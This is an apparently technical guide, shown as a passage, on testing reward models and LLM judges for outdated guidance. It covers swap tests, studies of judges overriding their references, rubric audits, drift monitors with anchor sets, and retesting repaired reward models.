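Weighting also makes the result less precise. The weighted pairs here carry about as much information as 20 equally weighted pairs, according to the standard approximation (Σw)² / Σw², before any correction for pairs that share a revision. The weights are also partly a matter of opinion. The unweighted rate should therefore appear alongside the weighted one, with a list of every serious failure.

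No single pass mark would suit every reward model. If a reward model always prefers outdated answers, best-of-16 sampling returns one 81% of the time when the policy model writes them in 10% of samples, but only 1.6% of the time when it writes them in 0.1%. Returning outdated answers 5% of the time might be acceptable for a tool that drafts notes for tax advisers to check, but far too often for one that gives dosing advice directly to patients.

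A team can still set a limit for one use, and should do so before running the test. It makes sense to apply the limit to the upper end of the interval, since a small test can produce a low rate by luck. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, a tester needs at least 59 independent pairs with no wins for the old answer. The 20 revisions in the worked example could not show this even if the reward model had passed every pair. These calculations assume one planned test, so a team that repeats the test every week needs sequential alarms instead.

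## Telling an outdated model from an outdated rubric or answer key

A grader can fail a test of current guidance even though it has learned the current rule. It may be using a rubric written before the revision, or a reference answer (a sample answer to compare others with) that follows the old rule. The prompt may lack the date that would show which rule applies. The answer key, which is the tester's list of correct answers and is never shown to the grader, may also be outdated. Identifying the cause is useful because a rubric or key is much easier to correct than the model's weights.

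### The swap test

To separate these causes, the tester grades the same contrast pairs several times, changing one input at a time. For an LLM judge, the tester prepares two versions of the rubric or reference, one for each rule. The tester then runs the judge eight times, using each version in all four combinations of with or without the date and with or without the text of the current guideline.

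In the password example, the old rubric gives five points for saying that NIST discourages scheduled password changes but still allows them, while the new rubric gives those points for saying that NIST prohibits them. The other lines stay the same. The guideline text is the relevant section of the 2025 revision. Every prompt concerns March 2026, so the new answer should score higher.

Four of the eight runs are enough to recognise most faults. The table shows which answer wins in each run. In the table, "rubric" also includes reference answers.

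| Old rubric | New rubric | New rubric and date | New rubric, date and guideline text | Likely cause of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | New | New | New | The old rubric |
| Tie | New | New | New | The old rubric had no line about this rule |
| Old | Old | New | New | The missing date |
| Old | Old | Old | New | The weights: the judge has not learned the new rule but accepts it from the guideline |
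| Old | Old | Old | Old | The weights, or a preference for the old answer's wording |
| New | New | New | New | The answer key, if the tester still counts these verdicts as failures |

The other four runs mainly show what happens when the inputs conflict. A judge given the old rubric and the current guideline text can't follow both. Choosing the new answer protects users, but the expired rubric goes unnoticed. Judges may also follow the outdated input without flagging it, as they did with incomplete records of replaced internet standards.

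Results will vary from pair to pair, so the tester should compare the runs by the share of pairs in which the old answer wins. Suppose that share is 82% with the old rubric, 35% with the new one, 30% after adding the date and 8% after adding the guideline text as well. The old rubric then accounts for 47 percentage points, the missing date for 5 and the missing guideline text for 22. The old answer still wins in 8% of pairs after all three changes.

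This breakdown depends on the order in which the changes are made. If adding the text first, without the date, had cut the rate from 35% to 9%, the date would account for only 1 point. In that case, a fair report would give the date's contribution as 1 to 5 points and the text's as 22 to 26.

These runs need date controls too, because a judge that follows whatever text is in its prompt would pass the last run in the table but would also wrongly apply the 2025 revision to a question about June 2024.

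### What a scalar reward model rules out

A scalar reward model that accepts no instructions has no input for a rubric or a reference answer, so the tester can't swap either. Pasting a rubric into the user's message wouldn't be equivalent, because the model would score each answer as a reply to an odd message, and any change in the margin might come from the oddness.

The tester can add a date or the guideline text to the prompt, since a user might supply them, but can't tell the model to treat the text as authoritative. If adding the guideline text makes the model score the new answer above the old one, the model probably hadn't learned the new rule. If the gap between the scores hardly changes, the model may strongly prefer the old rule, or it may pay little attention to prompts, as some reward models for mathematics do.

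Correcting the answer key works for any grader and needs no new runs, because the tester can re-mark the existing scores. Suppose a reward model fails 30 of 100 pairs, and an expert finds 20 outdated labels, 18 of them among the failures. Correcting the labels turns those 18 failures into passes and the other two pairs from passes into failures, leaving 14 failures.

### An expired key in cancer care

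The clearest case of an outdated answer key comes from *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which studied question-answering models rather than reward models. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2,530 items drawn from the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. These items covered recommendations that the model had rejected before this training. The most successful training format grouped several patient cases under one shared list of possible answers.

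Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) built the *MedGUIDE* benchmark from 55 decision trees in earlier NCCN guidelines. For each question, language models described a patient who fits one path through a tree. The correct answer is the recommendation at the end of that path, and the wrong options are the recommendations at the ends of other paths. The answer key does not change when the NCCN revises a tree.

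Experts working with Huang and colleagues found that 92.2% of the liver-cancer questions still agreed with the latest guideline. For non-small-cell lung cancer, whose guideline goes through four to six versions a year, the figure was 43.8%.

The researchers also built SEER-Bench, a set of 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. Each case leaves out part of a tumour's stage, which the model has to work out. Physicians checked every case against the latest guidelines. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

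| Test | State of the key | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGUIDE, liver | 92.2% current | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| MedGUIDE, lung | 43.8% current | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| SEER-Bench, liver | Current | 63.9% | 80.8% |
| SEER-Bench, lung | Current | 44.8% | 58.4% |

Accuracy rose from 57.6% to 64.8% on SEER-Bench as a whole, and from 54.5% to 62.4% on cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions.

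The lung results fell on MedGUIDE but rose on SEER-Bench, which suggests that the expired key, rather than the model, caused the fall. But SEER-Bench tests staging and MedGUIDE tests choosing the next step in a patient's care, so a model could get better at one and worse at the other.

#### Other explanations for the fall

A little arithmetic shows how much the key can explain. Let a be the model's accuracy on lung questions whose key is still valid, and b the share of the other questions on which it picks the expired answer. Then

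MedGUIDE lung score = 0.438a + 0.562b

If training had worked perfectly on the expired questions, b would be 0, and a score of 23.2% would mean that a was 53%. If the model still picked some expired answers, a was lower. The trained model therefore got at most about half of the valid lung questions right, so the expired key may explain the fall in the score but can't fully explain why the score was low.

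Some much larger models also did well on the same key, with GPT-5.4 scoring 82.1% and Gemini-3.1-Pro 85.1%. Even if GPT-5.4 got every valid question right, it must have picked the expired answer on at least 68% of the questions with expired answers. It may have learned the old guideline thoroughly, or the keyed answer may often still have been the best option, because all the options come from the old tree and may not include the new recommendation. In that case, an up-to-date model would have to choose the nearest option or guess.

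Training may also have damaged the model. This seems less likely for the version in the table, because its score rose slightly, from 0.247 to 0.263, on HealthBench Professional, a test based on real clinicians' chats. Giving the untrained model retrieved passages, without changing its weights, also lowered its lung score, to 25.0%. However, its HealthBench Professional score fell too, to 0.177, so the passages may have distracted it.

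All eight updating methods in the study left the lung cancer score below its original 32.7%. AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly, also lowered the liver score to 55.7%, so damage to the model probably explains part of the drop in lung cancer scores for some methods.

Huang and colleagues don't report a significance test for the lung result or separate scores for valid and expired questions. Since their experts had already judged which questions were still valid, splitting the scores should be easy. If an expired key caused the result, scores should have held steady or risen on the valid questions and fallen on the expired ones. The lung result is decent evidence of an expired key, but other causes may have contributed.

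### When a judge overrides its reference

If the swap test suggests that the reference is outdated, correcting it may not be enough. A judge sometimes grades answers by what it learned in training, including old rules from its base model, even when the reference contradicts it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this on 13 LLM judges. They took questions from four general-knowledge data sets and replaced the reference answer with a false one, keeping only replacements that contradicted the judge's own answer. They also wrote one answer to match each reference. This gives four combinations:

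| | Answer matches original | Answer matches replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Original reference** | Correct | Incorrect |
| **Replacement reference** | Incorrect | Correct |

Each judge had to mark answers by the reference, even if the reference was false. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some judges lost when the reference was replaced. A random replacement is another answer of the same type from the data set, and a plausible replacement is a credible wrong answer written by GPT-5. SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes many facts that change over time.

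| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | None |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

With random replacement references on SciQ, Llama-3.3-70B judged only 36.2% of answers correctly, which is worse than guessing. The judges' most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the replacement reference, like marking $15,750 as incorrect in the tax example even though the corrected reference also gives $15,750. Accuracy barely dropped when the replacement agreed with what the judge had learned in training, so the judges could follow instructions and were probably relying on their training instead of the reference.

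Lee and colleagues conclude that greater model capacity does not remove the problem. Their results support this for size, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. But the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost much less than the standard one, and GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any data set. A correct reference may therefore be enough for some stronger judges, although a tester should confirm this with the swap test.

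Changing the instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. Telling it more firmly how to use the reference cut its loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points for random replacements, but only from 22.0 to 20.2 for plausible ones. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the loss for plausible replacements on all four data sets, including from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA, but increased the loss for random replacements on SciQ to 66.2 points.

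A revised guideline usually replaces one credible value with another, so the results for plausible replacements are probably more relevant. The judges' performance also dropped less on fast-changing facts, perhaps because they favored the original answers less strongly. Judges may therefore follow a new reference more readily for a tax amount that changes every year than for a recommendation that stood for decades. However, the replacement references were all false, and the study did not test a real revision.

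#### A smaller study of one judge

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, report a similar problem in a much smaller sample. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 answers, with a reference available to GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, and 0.90 between the humans themselves. In the disagreements, they found that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge. Fifty examples are too few to show how often this happens.

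The published example may reflect how GPT-4o handles safety more than a failure to accept new facts. The question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The response gave the same answer but repeated advice from an absurd source passage, including putting motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was harmful, and many developers would want a judge to flag such advice.

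In the same study, models that had to answer only from a supplied passage did better when the researchers repeated the passage, sometimes by as much as when they added an explanation of the conflict. Repeating a corrected reference might also be an easy way to help a judge, although Sun and colleagues did not test this on judges. The remaining errors favoured the answer that appeared more often in the context, so a fair swap test should mention the rule equally often in each version of the rubric or reference.

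A judge that follows its references more closely will also follow outdated ones more closely, so someone still has to keep the references up to date.

### Rubrics that don't mention the changed number

A rubric can also fail by leaving out the rule that changed. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well medical rubrics detect a single error. They took answers written by the OpenAI model o3 and had another model insert one mistake into each, such as a blood-pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80. When they graded both versions with each benchmark's own rubric, the most common result on all three benchmarks was that the two received the same score.

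On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the paired AUROC was 0.599. Ties again count as half, so the AUROC equals 1 minus the old-answer rate if the inserted error is treated as the old rule. The wrong version therefore got about 40% of the credit, largely because many pairs tied.

Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They agreed unanimously on some types of error, including wrong doses and wrong thresholds, yet these were among the errors the rubrics detected least well. Farrow and colleagues suggest that rubric writers can't easily list in advance every number an answer might get wrong.

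This matters for outdated guidance because revisions often change these numbers. About 16% of the revisions in Zeng and colleagues' collection changed a dose, schedule or threshold. However, the inserted errors were not old guidance, so the study measures what rubrics cover, not whether they are outdated.

Detailed rubrics worked better when they included lines that checked particular facts. In a separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues removed those lines. On the hardest errors, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A rubric for the standard deduction should therefore state the amount, because a line that only asks for "accurate tax information" leaves the judge to rely on its own knowledge. The line with the amount will become outdated when the deduction changes, so it needs a review date.

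Farrow and colleagues also tried adding criteria for known types of error. With a criterion about fabricated evidence, the judge detected 90.6% of the invented studies and guidelines, but it also flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly those published after its training ended. Such a judge might penalise an answer for citing the newest guideline.

Checking claims against web searches had a similar drawback. On 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, the search method selected the inserted error for checking in 88.7% of cases and flagged it as unsupported in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, though some of those flags may have been right, since nobody had verified the answers. Limiting the search to the guideline in force on the relevant date might reduce false alarms.

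### Auditing a rubric on resuscitation

One HealthBench prompt shows how to check a rubric line by line. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it with four of its ten criteria. In the prompt, an emergency physician asks about new updates to guidance on in-hospital cardiac arrest, including chest compression depth, the interval between doses of drugs that raise blood pressure, and airway management. The prompt has no date, but the criteria refer to a 2023 update.

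The American Heart Association published new guidelines in October 2025, five months after OpenAI released HealthBench, so an audit has to compare each HealthBench criterion with the 2025 text. The Association grades its recommendations by strength, from Class 1 (strong) to Class 2b (weak), and a revision can change the class without changing the recommended treatment.

| Criterion | Points | What to check in the 2025 guidelines |
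|---|---|---|
| States that compression depth remains 2–2.4 inches (5–6 cm), with no change in the 2023 update | +10 | The depth, and any change in its wording |
| Notes that vasopressin no longer replaces epinephrine but may be considered alongside it (Class 2b) | +8 | Whether the combination is still an option, and its class |
| Claims that vasopressin alone should replace epinephrine | −6 | Whether this is still wrong |
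| Fails to mention waveform capnography as the standard way to confirm that a breathing tube is in place | −4 | Whether this is still a Class 1 recommendation |

The newer publication date alone doesn't show that any of these criteria is outdated, because new guidelines often repeat old recommendations. The medical content should count as unchecked until a resuscitation specialist has made the comparison. The specialist also needs the other six criteria, because one of them may cover the dosing interval the physician asked about.

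The first criterion has a problem regardless of the comparison. A physician who asks about new updates in 2026 probably means the 2025 guidelines. A strict judge might withhold the ten points from an answer that gives the correct depth from those guidelines but doesn't mention 2023. In the swap test's terms, the fault would be a missing date, even if the recommended depth is the same.

An editor could fix this by dating the prompt to 2024, so that the reference to the 2023 update remains appropriate, or by rewriting the criterion around the current guidelines once the specialist has confirmed the depth. Grading the same answers with the original and rewritten rubrics would show how many points depend on the wording.

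An outdated criterion can also end up in preference data. Li and colleagues used HealthBench rubrics to build pairs of responses for predicting how well a base model will perform after further training. One language model rewrote the preferred response until another confirmed that it met every criterion. The rejected response was written to break one to five criteria. If one of the criteria reflected superseded guidance, the preferred response would have to follow that guidance, and a rejected response that broke only that criterion might be the up-to-date one.

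Human reviewers agreed with the labels on 92% of 100 pairs sampled from all the study's data sets. But they were checking whether the responses met or broke the intended criteria, so they would not have caught an outdated criterion.

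## Monitoring reward scores after deployment

A scalar reward model with fixed weights gives an answer the same score before and after a guideline changes, so its average score can stay flat while the scores become wrong. In the screening example, the starting age fell from 50 to 45 on 1 March 2026, and the reward model gives "50" a score of 2.1 and "45" a score of 0.9. If the policy model answers "50" nine times out of ten, the average reward is 1.98 in both February and April, although the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 10%.

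The average score on the chart can also fall when the policy model improves. If developers update the model so that it answers "45" nine times out of ten, the average falls to 1.02. A team that watched only this chart might undo the update.

### What ordinary drift alarms detect

An input-drift alarm compares recent prompts with earlier ones, and may go off after a well-publicised revision because people start asking about it. A score-drift alarm compares recent scores with earlier ones, and may go off when someone changes the policy model or the reward model. Neither alarm checks whether the scores are right. A patient who asks when to start screening also uses much the same words before and after the revision. *Position* (2026), which argues for systems that keep learning after deployment, lists changed regulations among the reasons desirable behaviour can shift while the environment stays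 stable.

Even when the inputs change, alarms based on overall text differences or average scores can miss an increase in errors. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, trained a classifier to flag toxic comments and tested it on comments from a later period. The distance between the old and new text was 0.078, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30, and the average predicted toxicity moved by less than 0.001. But the share of comments that were toxic but unflagged rose by 1.2 percentage points, more than twice the threshold for that measure. The only alarms that went off relied on human annotations.

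In a second test, on hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, the classifier's uncertainty rose sharply and set off an alarm without any new labels. Score-based alarms are therefore worth having for large changes in content. A revised guideline is harder to detect, because the comments in both tests had changed but the definition of toxicity had not. Revising a guideline does not by itself make an outdated reward model less certain about "50".

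### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

LLM judges add another problem, because a provider can update the model without notice. If the scores then fall, the team doesn't know whether the answers got worse or the judge got stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a monitor to separate the two:

1. A cheap judge scores every answer on several criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness.
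2. A stronger judge scores a random sample of the answers, 30% in the main set-up, and the monitor uses these scores to correct the cheap judge's.
3. After every five answers, the strong judge also re-scores one item from an anchor set, a fixed collection of 200 items that people labelled before monitoring began.
4. One running test looks for a fall in the quality of new answers, and another looks for a change in the gap between the strong judge and the human labels.
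5. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and attributes the change to the system or the judge.

A call to the strong judge costs eight times as much as a call to the cheap one. The main set-up, including the anchors, costs about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every answer.

The anchors work because their items and labels are fixed, so only a change in the judge, not a better or worse policy model, can change the gap.

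#### Evidence that a team can check at any time

For each anchor, let y be the judge's score and h the human label, both between 0 and 1. The monitor rescales the gap between them to

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A value of 0.5 means that the judge agrees with the label, and a lower value means that it is stricter. Let q be the average of g when monitoring starts. To test for a stricter judge, the monitor starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each re-score by

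e = 1 + λ(q − g)

A second total, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Each total works like a gambler's winnings, where λ is the size of the bet and can depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, every bet is fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the total ever reaches K is at most 1/K, however often the team checks. With five criteria, two directions and an overall false-alarm limit of 10%, the threshold K is 2 × 5 / 0.1 = 100.

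Suppose q is 0.5 and a new prompt makes the judge score every anchor 0.15 lower. Each g falls by 0.075, so with λ = 1 the total grows by 7.5% per re-score and passes 100 after 64 re-scores, or 320 answers. Real scores are noisier, and detecting a stricter prompt that lowered helpfulness scores by about this much took a median of 370 answers.

#### The attribution rule

A stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, so it can set off both alarms. Let t_main be the time of the alarm on new answers, t_anchor the time of the alarm on the anchors, and W a waiting period. The verdict is

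- "judge" if the anchor alarm goes off, and does so before t_main + W or at that point
- "system" if the main alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W
- "none" if neither goes off.

If both the judge and the system change, the verdict is "judge", because the main alarm can't be trusted until someone checks the judge.

#### Results

Li tested the monitor on a data set of general assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries (TL;DR). Each run used a random stream of 1,200 items, and Li introduced any change after the first 300.

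| Test | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Newer, more lenient judge model: correct verdicts | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt, W = 300: correct verdicts | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| No change: false "judge" verdicts | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| No change: false alarms from a repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The z-test in the last row compares recent anchor scores with the starting average at a 5% significance level, and Li describes it as standard industry practice. A single test would give a false alarm about 5% of the time, but here the test was repeated after every re-score, so the chance of a false alarm grew. In 60 runs on the assistant answers, 16 of its alarms came before the judge had changed.

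The monitor detected the version change in all 60 runs, but every run used the same switch from one Gemini model to another, and other version changes could be subtler. The newer model was also more lenient, and the main test detects only falls in quality, so this switch was unlikely to cause a false "system" verdict. The stricter prompt is therefore a better test of attribution.

The result also depends on enough anchors. With only 50 anchors, re-scored after every 20 answers, the monitor detected the new model in 4 of 60 runs. With an artificially stricter judge and the same anchor setup, it wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the assistant answers.

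The main test runs separately for each topic. When Li pooled the topics, the test never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one of them. A revised professional guideline usually affects a small share of traffic, so a pooled average would probably hide its effect too.

### When the standard moves but the labels don't

Li's monitor assumes that the human labels stay correct. A revised guideline breaks this assumption, so all three verdicts can mislead. The table covers the case where the grader learned the old rule, the policy model was also following it, and enough items concern the rule to set off an alarm.

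| After the guideline changes | New answers' scores | Gap on frozen anchors | Verdict | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | Flat | Flat | None | The judge and the policy model are both out of date |
| The policy model adopts the new rule | Fall | Flat | System | Only the judge is out of date |
| The judge adopts the new rule | Fall | Changes | Judge | The policy model and the anchor labels are out of date |

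The last two verdicts would penalise an improvement. Li acknowledges that the anchors become harder to interpret if a criterion's meaning changes, and recommends relabelling them periodically. But no alarm goes off in the first row, so a team that relabels once a year could keep using an outdated judge for most of that year.

In practice, even the third row might not trigger an alarm. If two of the 200 anchors concern the changed rule and the judge's scores on both move by 0.5, the average gap moves by only 0.005. The switch between Gemini models moved some averages by about 0.07, and the monitor still needed around 500 answers to detect it.

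A scalar reward model should give frozen anchors the same scores every time, apart from tiny numerical differences between machines. If the scores differ by more than that, a single comparison is enough to show that someone has replaced the weights or changed the software, without a betting-based test. Matching scores do not show whether those scores are still right.

#### A second anchor set

One possible remedy, which appears to be untested, is to keep two anchor sets. The first covers guidance that hasn't changed, and its labels stay fixed, so it shows whether the grader itself has changed. The second covers rules that have a change record, and experts relabel the affected items whenever someone adds a record. For a scalar reward model, each item would be a contrast pair, labeled with the answer that should score higher.

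The new labels replace the old ones on the date the new guidelines take effect, and the old labels stay on file with their dates. Comparing the two sets gives four cases.

| First set | Second set, new labels | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Agrees | The grader applies the new rule |
| Unchanged | Disagrees | The grader is out of date on the revised rules |
| Changed | Agrees | Something has altered the grader, but it applies the new rule |
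| Changed | Disagrees | Something has altered the grader, and the team has to find out what before interpreting the second set |

The second set needs only one planned test, run on the date given in the change record and using the statistics for a single run. A continuous test like Li's is for changes that could come at any time. A team that tests many revisions a year still needs to correct for multiple tests.

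Each revision may have only a few items, which makes its result imprecise, but the results should still stay separate by revision.

### Monitoring with few expert labels

The second anchor set tests prepared items, so it can't show how often the grader goes wrong on real traffic. That requires expert labels on live cases, which are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few expert labels with many automatic ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

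error rate = A + (B − C)

A is the error rate on the cases without expert labels, measured against the automatic labels. B is the error rate on the expert-labelled cases, measured against the expert labels, and C is the error rate on those same cases, measured against the automatic labels. For a reward model, an error would be a pair in which the wrong answer scores higher.

Suppose an LLM judge supplies the automatic labels and flags errors in 10% of the pairs that experts did not label. On the pairs that experts did label, the judge flags errors in 12% and the experts find them in 25%. The estimated error rate is 10 + 25 − 12 = 23%. The judge may have missed errors because it learned the same old rule as the reward model, but the expert labels correct for this on average, provided the experts apply the current guidance.

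The monitor averages the error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower confidence limit for this average exceeds the upper limit for the initial error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. As in Li's monitor, the limit on false alarms holds however long monitoring lasts.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering model, with one expert-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, versus about step 530 with expert labels alone. With a better automatic labeller, GPT-4.1, and an adaptive weight on its labels, the alarm came at about step 450.

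The saving is modest, even with a generous false-alarm limit of 25%. A stricter limit would delay the alarm. The running average also responds slowly after a long period with few errors. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 25%, the average takes more than 330 further steps to pass 10%, even with perfect information. Restarting the average at each change record would avoid this delay, but the false-alarm limit would then apply to each restart separately.

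### Recalibrating a judge's prompt

In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) update the judge's prompt automatically. One component determines when to update it, a second selects the method, a third retrieves past cases with human feedback, and a fourth writes the new prompt. The methods include rewriting the rubric and choosing better worked examples.

They tested the system on conversations with shopping chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. After 214 of the 500 cases, the mix of good and bad conversations changed abruptly. The results below are for one type of stream, with GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, and compare a method that rewrites the rubric with the unchanged original prompt.

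| Period | Change in the judge's error |
|---|---|
| Just before the shift | 58% lower |
| Just after the shift | 12% higher |
| After the next scheduled update | 11% lower |
| After the final update | 25% lower |

The rewritten rubric was therefore worse than the original immediately after the shift. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that it had become too specialised to the earlier cases, though they didn't test this directly. Other methods did better, and all twelve combinations of judge and method beat the original prompt by the end, though most didn't regain the advantage they had before the shift.

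Updating in response to errors worked better than following a schedule. When the system updated this rubric whenever the average error over 20 recent cases reached 0.4 points, the overall error was 0.47, compared with 0.53 when it followed the schedule. Responding quickly to errors required more updates, which cost money.

This evidence transfers only partly to guidelines. The conversations changed but the rating standard didn't, and human ratings were available immediately after every case. An error trigger could also miss a narrow revision. If one case in 20 concerns the changed rule and the judge is off by 2 points on those cases, the average error rises by only 0.1. A change record is a better trigger because the team can update the rubric the day the change takes effect instead of waiting for mistakes. None of this helps with a scalar reward model, which has no prompt to rewrite.

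### A routine that starts with a change record

Continuous alarms can detect unannounced changes in prompts, graders and policy models, while change records can trigger tests of whether the scores are still right. The routine below is a reasonable combination of the two, though nobody appears to have evaluated it as a whole.

Monitoring depends on someone noticing that a guideline has been revised, because a revision nobody records triggers no test or alarm. One person should be responsible for checking each source of guidance on a schedule, such as every autumn for US tax amounts.

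#### Run the contrast pairs

When someone adds a record, the team writes contrast pairs and date controls and runs them on every grader in use, including the LLM judge that filters training data and the reward model that ranks answers. If the body publishes the rule before it takes effect, the team can test and repair the graders in the meantime.

Running the same pairs on the same scalar reward model every week would add nothing, because the scores won't change. The pairs need to be rerun only when the weights, the prompt format or the guidance changes. For an LLM judge behind a provider's interface, an alarm on the frozen anchors is another reason to rerun the pairs.

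#### Audit high-reward answers

Experts should also read a random sample of the answers the system selects on the affected topics, because contrast pairs don't show what users receive. If 10% of the selected answers follow the old rule, a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

Comparing the selected answers with a sample of unselected ones helps show whether the reward model is making the problem worse or only failing to remove the policy model's outdated advice.

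A continuing audit can use the same kind of betting test as Li's monitor. Suppose the team will tolerate outdated advice in up to 5% of selected answers. It starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each expert check by

1 + 2(x − 0.05)

where x is 1 if the answer is outdated and 0 if it isn't. An outdated answer multiplies the total by 2.9 and a current one by 0.9. An alarm at 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false one below 5%. Three outdated answers at the start would be enough to set it off. If the true rate is 20%, the alarm takes roughly 25 checks on average, but at 10% it takes more than 250. A small audit can therefore find a serious problem quickly but is slow to find a mild one.

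#### Compare with a grader that has the current text

An LLM judge with the date and the relevant section of the guideline in its prompt can check many more answers than an expert can. The team compares the judge's rankings with the reward model's on live answers in the affected topics and sends the disagreements to an expert. The judge has to pass the contrast pairs first, because some judges follow what they learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it. The expert should also see a few cases where the judge and the reward model agree, in case both are wrong.

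The cost of these checks is a reason to limit them to affected topics. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues report that graders writing out a judgment were about five times slower than scalar ones in fairly controlled comparisons, and over 100 times slower in some others. They suggest scoring everything with a cheap model and reserving the expensive one for uncertain, high-stakes or top-ranked answers. If 2% of traffic concerns recently revised rules and the judge costs five times as much per answer, checking all of that 2% would add about 10% to the cost of scoring.

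#### Track old advice during training

During reinforcement learning, an outdated reward model can train the policy model to prefer the old rule even as reward scores rise. For example, if the average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.9 during a training run while the share of answers that follow superseded guidance rises from 10% to 45%, someone monitoring only the average reward would think the training was succeeding.

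To detect an outdated reward model, the team can keep a fixed set of prompts about revised rules out of training and have each saved version of the policy model answer them. Text matching may be enough to count old tax amounts, but checking clinical advice will usually require an expert or a tested judge. If the reward and the share of answers with old advice rise together, the team should pause the run and test the reward model.

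*G-CAST* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maintains a purchasing agent on one of Alibaba's wholesale platforms. The agent's tools grew from 4 to 23 over four periods. The paper points out that a reward designed for the earlier tools may keep giving high scores to behaviour that breaks newer requirements. When a reliability check flags a possible error in the reward, the system pauses training until the reward passes an audit. The reward consists mainly of explicit rules in code, so correcting it is easier than retraining a scalar model.

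### Retesting after a repair

If developers repair a reward model by adding hundreds of comparisons in which the newer answer wins, the model may just learn to favour anything that looks new. Contrast pairs dated after the change won't reveal this, so the retest needs several sets of items that the developers didn't use in the repair.

| Test set | Result of a good repair | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
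| New prompts about the repaired rules | The new answer wins | The old answer still wins, so the model may have memorised the training examples |
| Revisions left out of the repair | The old answer wins no more often than before | The old answer wins more often |
| Guidance that hasn't changed | The correct answer wins as often as before | Accuracy falls |
| Date controls | The old answer wins | The new answer wins, which suggests overcorrection |
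| Decoys | The older guidance, still in force, wins | The newer document wins |

A repair won't necessarily improve results on unseen revisions, because a model can't learn the new standard deduction from comparisons about password rules. But if the base model has already learned the new deduction, the repair may train the reward model to use the date in the prompt, which could help with other rules. If the old answer loses more often on unseen revisions but still wins on their date controls, the model has probably learned something general. If it loses more often on both, the model has probably become biased towards newer answers.

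Suppose the old answer wins 60% of contrast pairs and 70% of date controls before the repair, and 10% and 15% afterwards. The lower win rate on contrast pairs is a large improvement, but date sensitivity, the gap between the two rates, has fallen from 10 points to 5. This reward model would now reward wrong advice about earlier tax years.

*DriftGuard* gives an example of overcorrection in a toxic-comment classifier rather than a reward model. To reduce this risk, Xin and colleagues reserved a quarter of the 800 examples in each update for harmless comments that the classifier was likely to flag. On the adversarial hate speech, the share of toxic comments detected rose from 71% to 85%. However, their figures for accuracy and missed comments imply that wrongly flagged comments also rose, from about 28% to 32% of all comments, which a team tracking only detection would have missed.

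#### Comparing the old and new versions

Yu and colleagues require a revised reward to pass four checks before it can affect training. It must correct the cases that prompted the change, preserve earlier correct judgments, differ sensibly from the old version when scoring the same stored examples, and work in a replay of past runs. The developers then do a trial training run, keeping the previous reward and policy model in case it fails.

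The side-by-side scoring is easy to adapt to a scalar reward model. The team scores a large collection of stored answer pairs with both versions and lists every pair whose order has reversed. Suppose 300 of 10,000 pairs reverse, and only 40 of those concern the repaired rules. An expert should look at a sample of the other 260, because those reversals were unintended.

The results should also be kept separate by topic and by risk, so that an improvement in password advice doesn't offset a decline in drug-dosing advice. *ESCROW* (2026), a maintenance method for business agents, reports pass rates for each category of case and runs every case several times to allow for random variation.

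Liu and colleagues recommend testing a reward model the way the system will use it. For reinforcement learning, that means training a policy model for a while and examining its advice.

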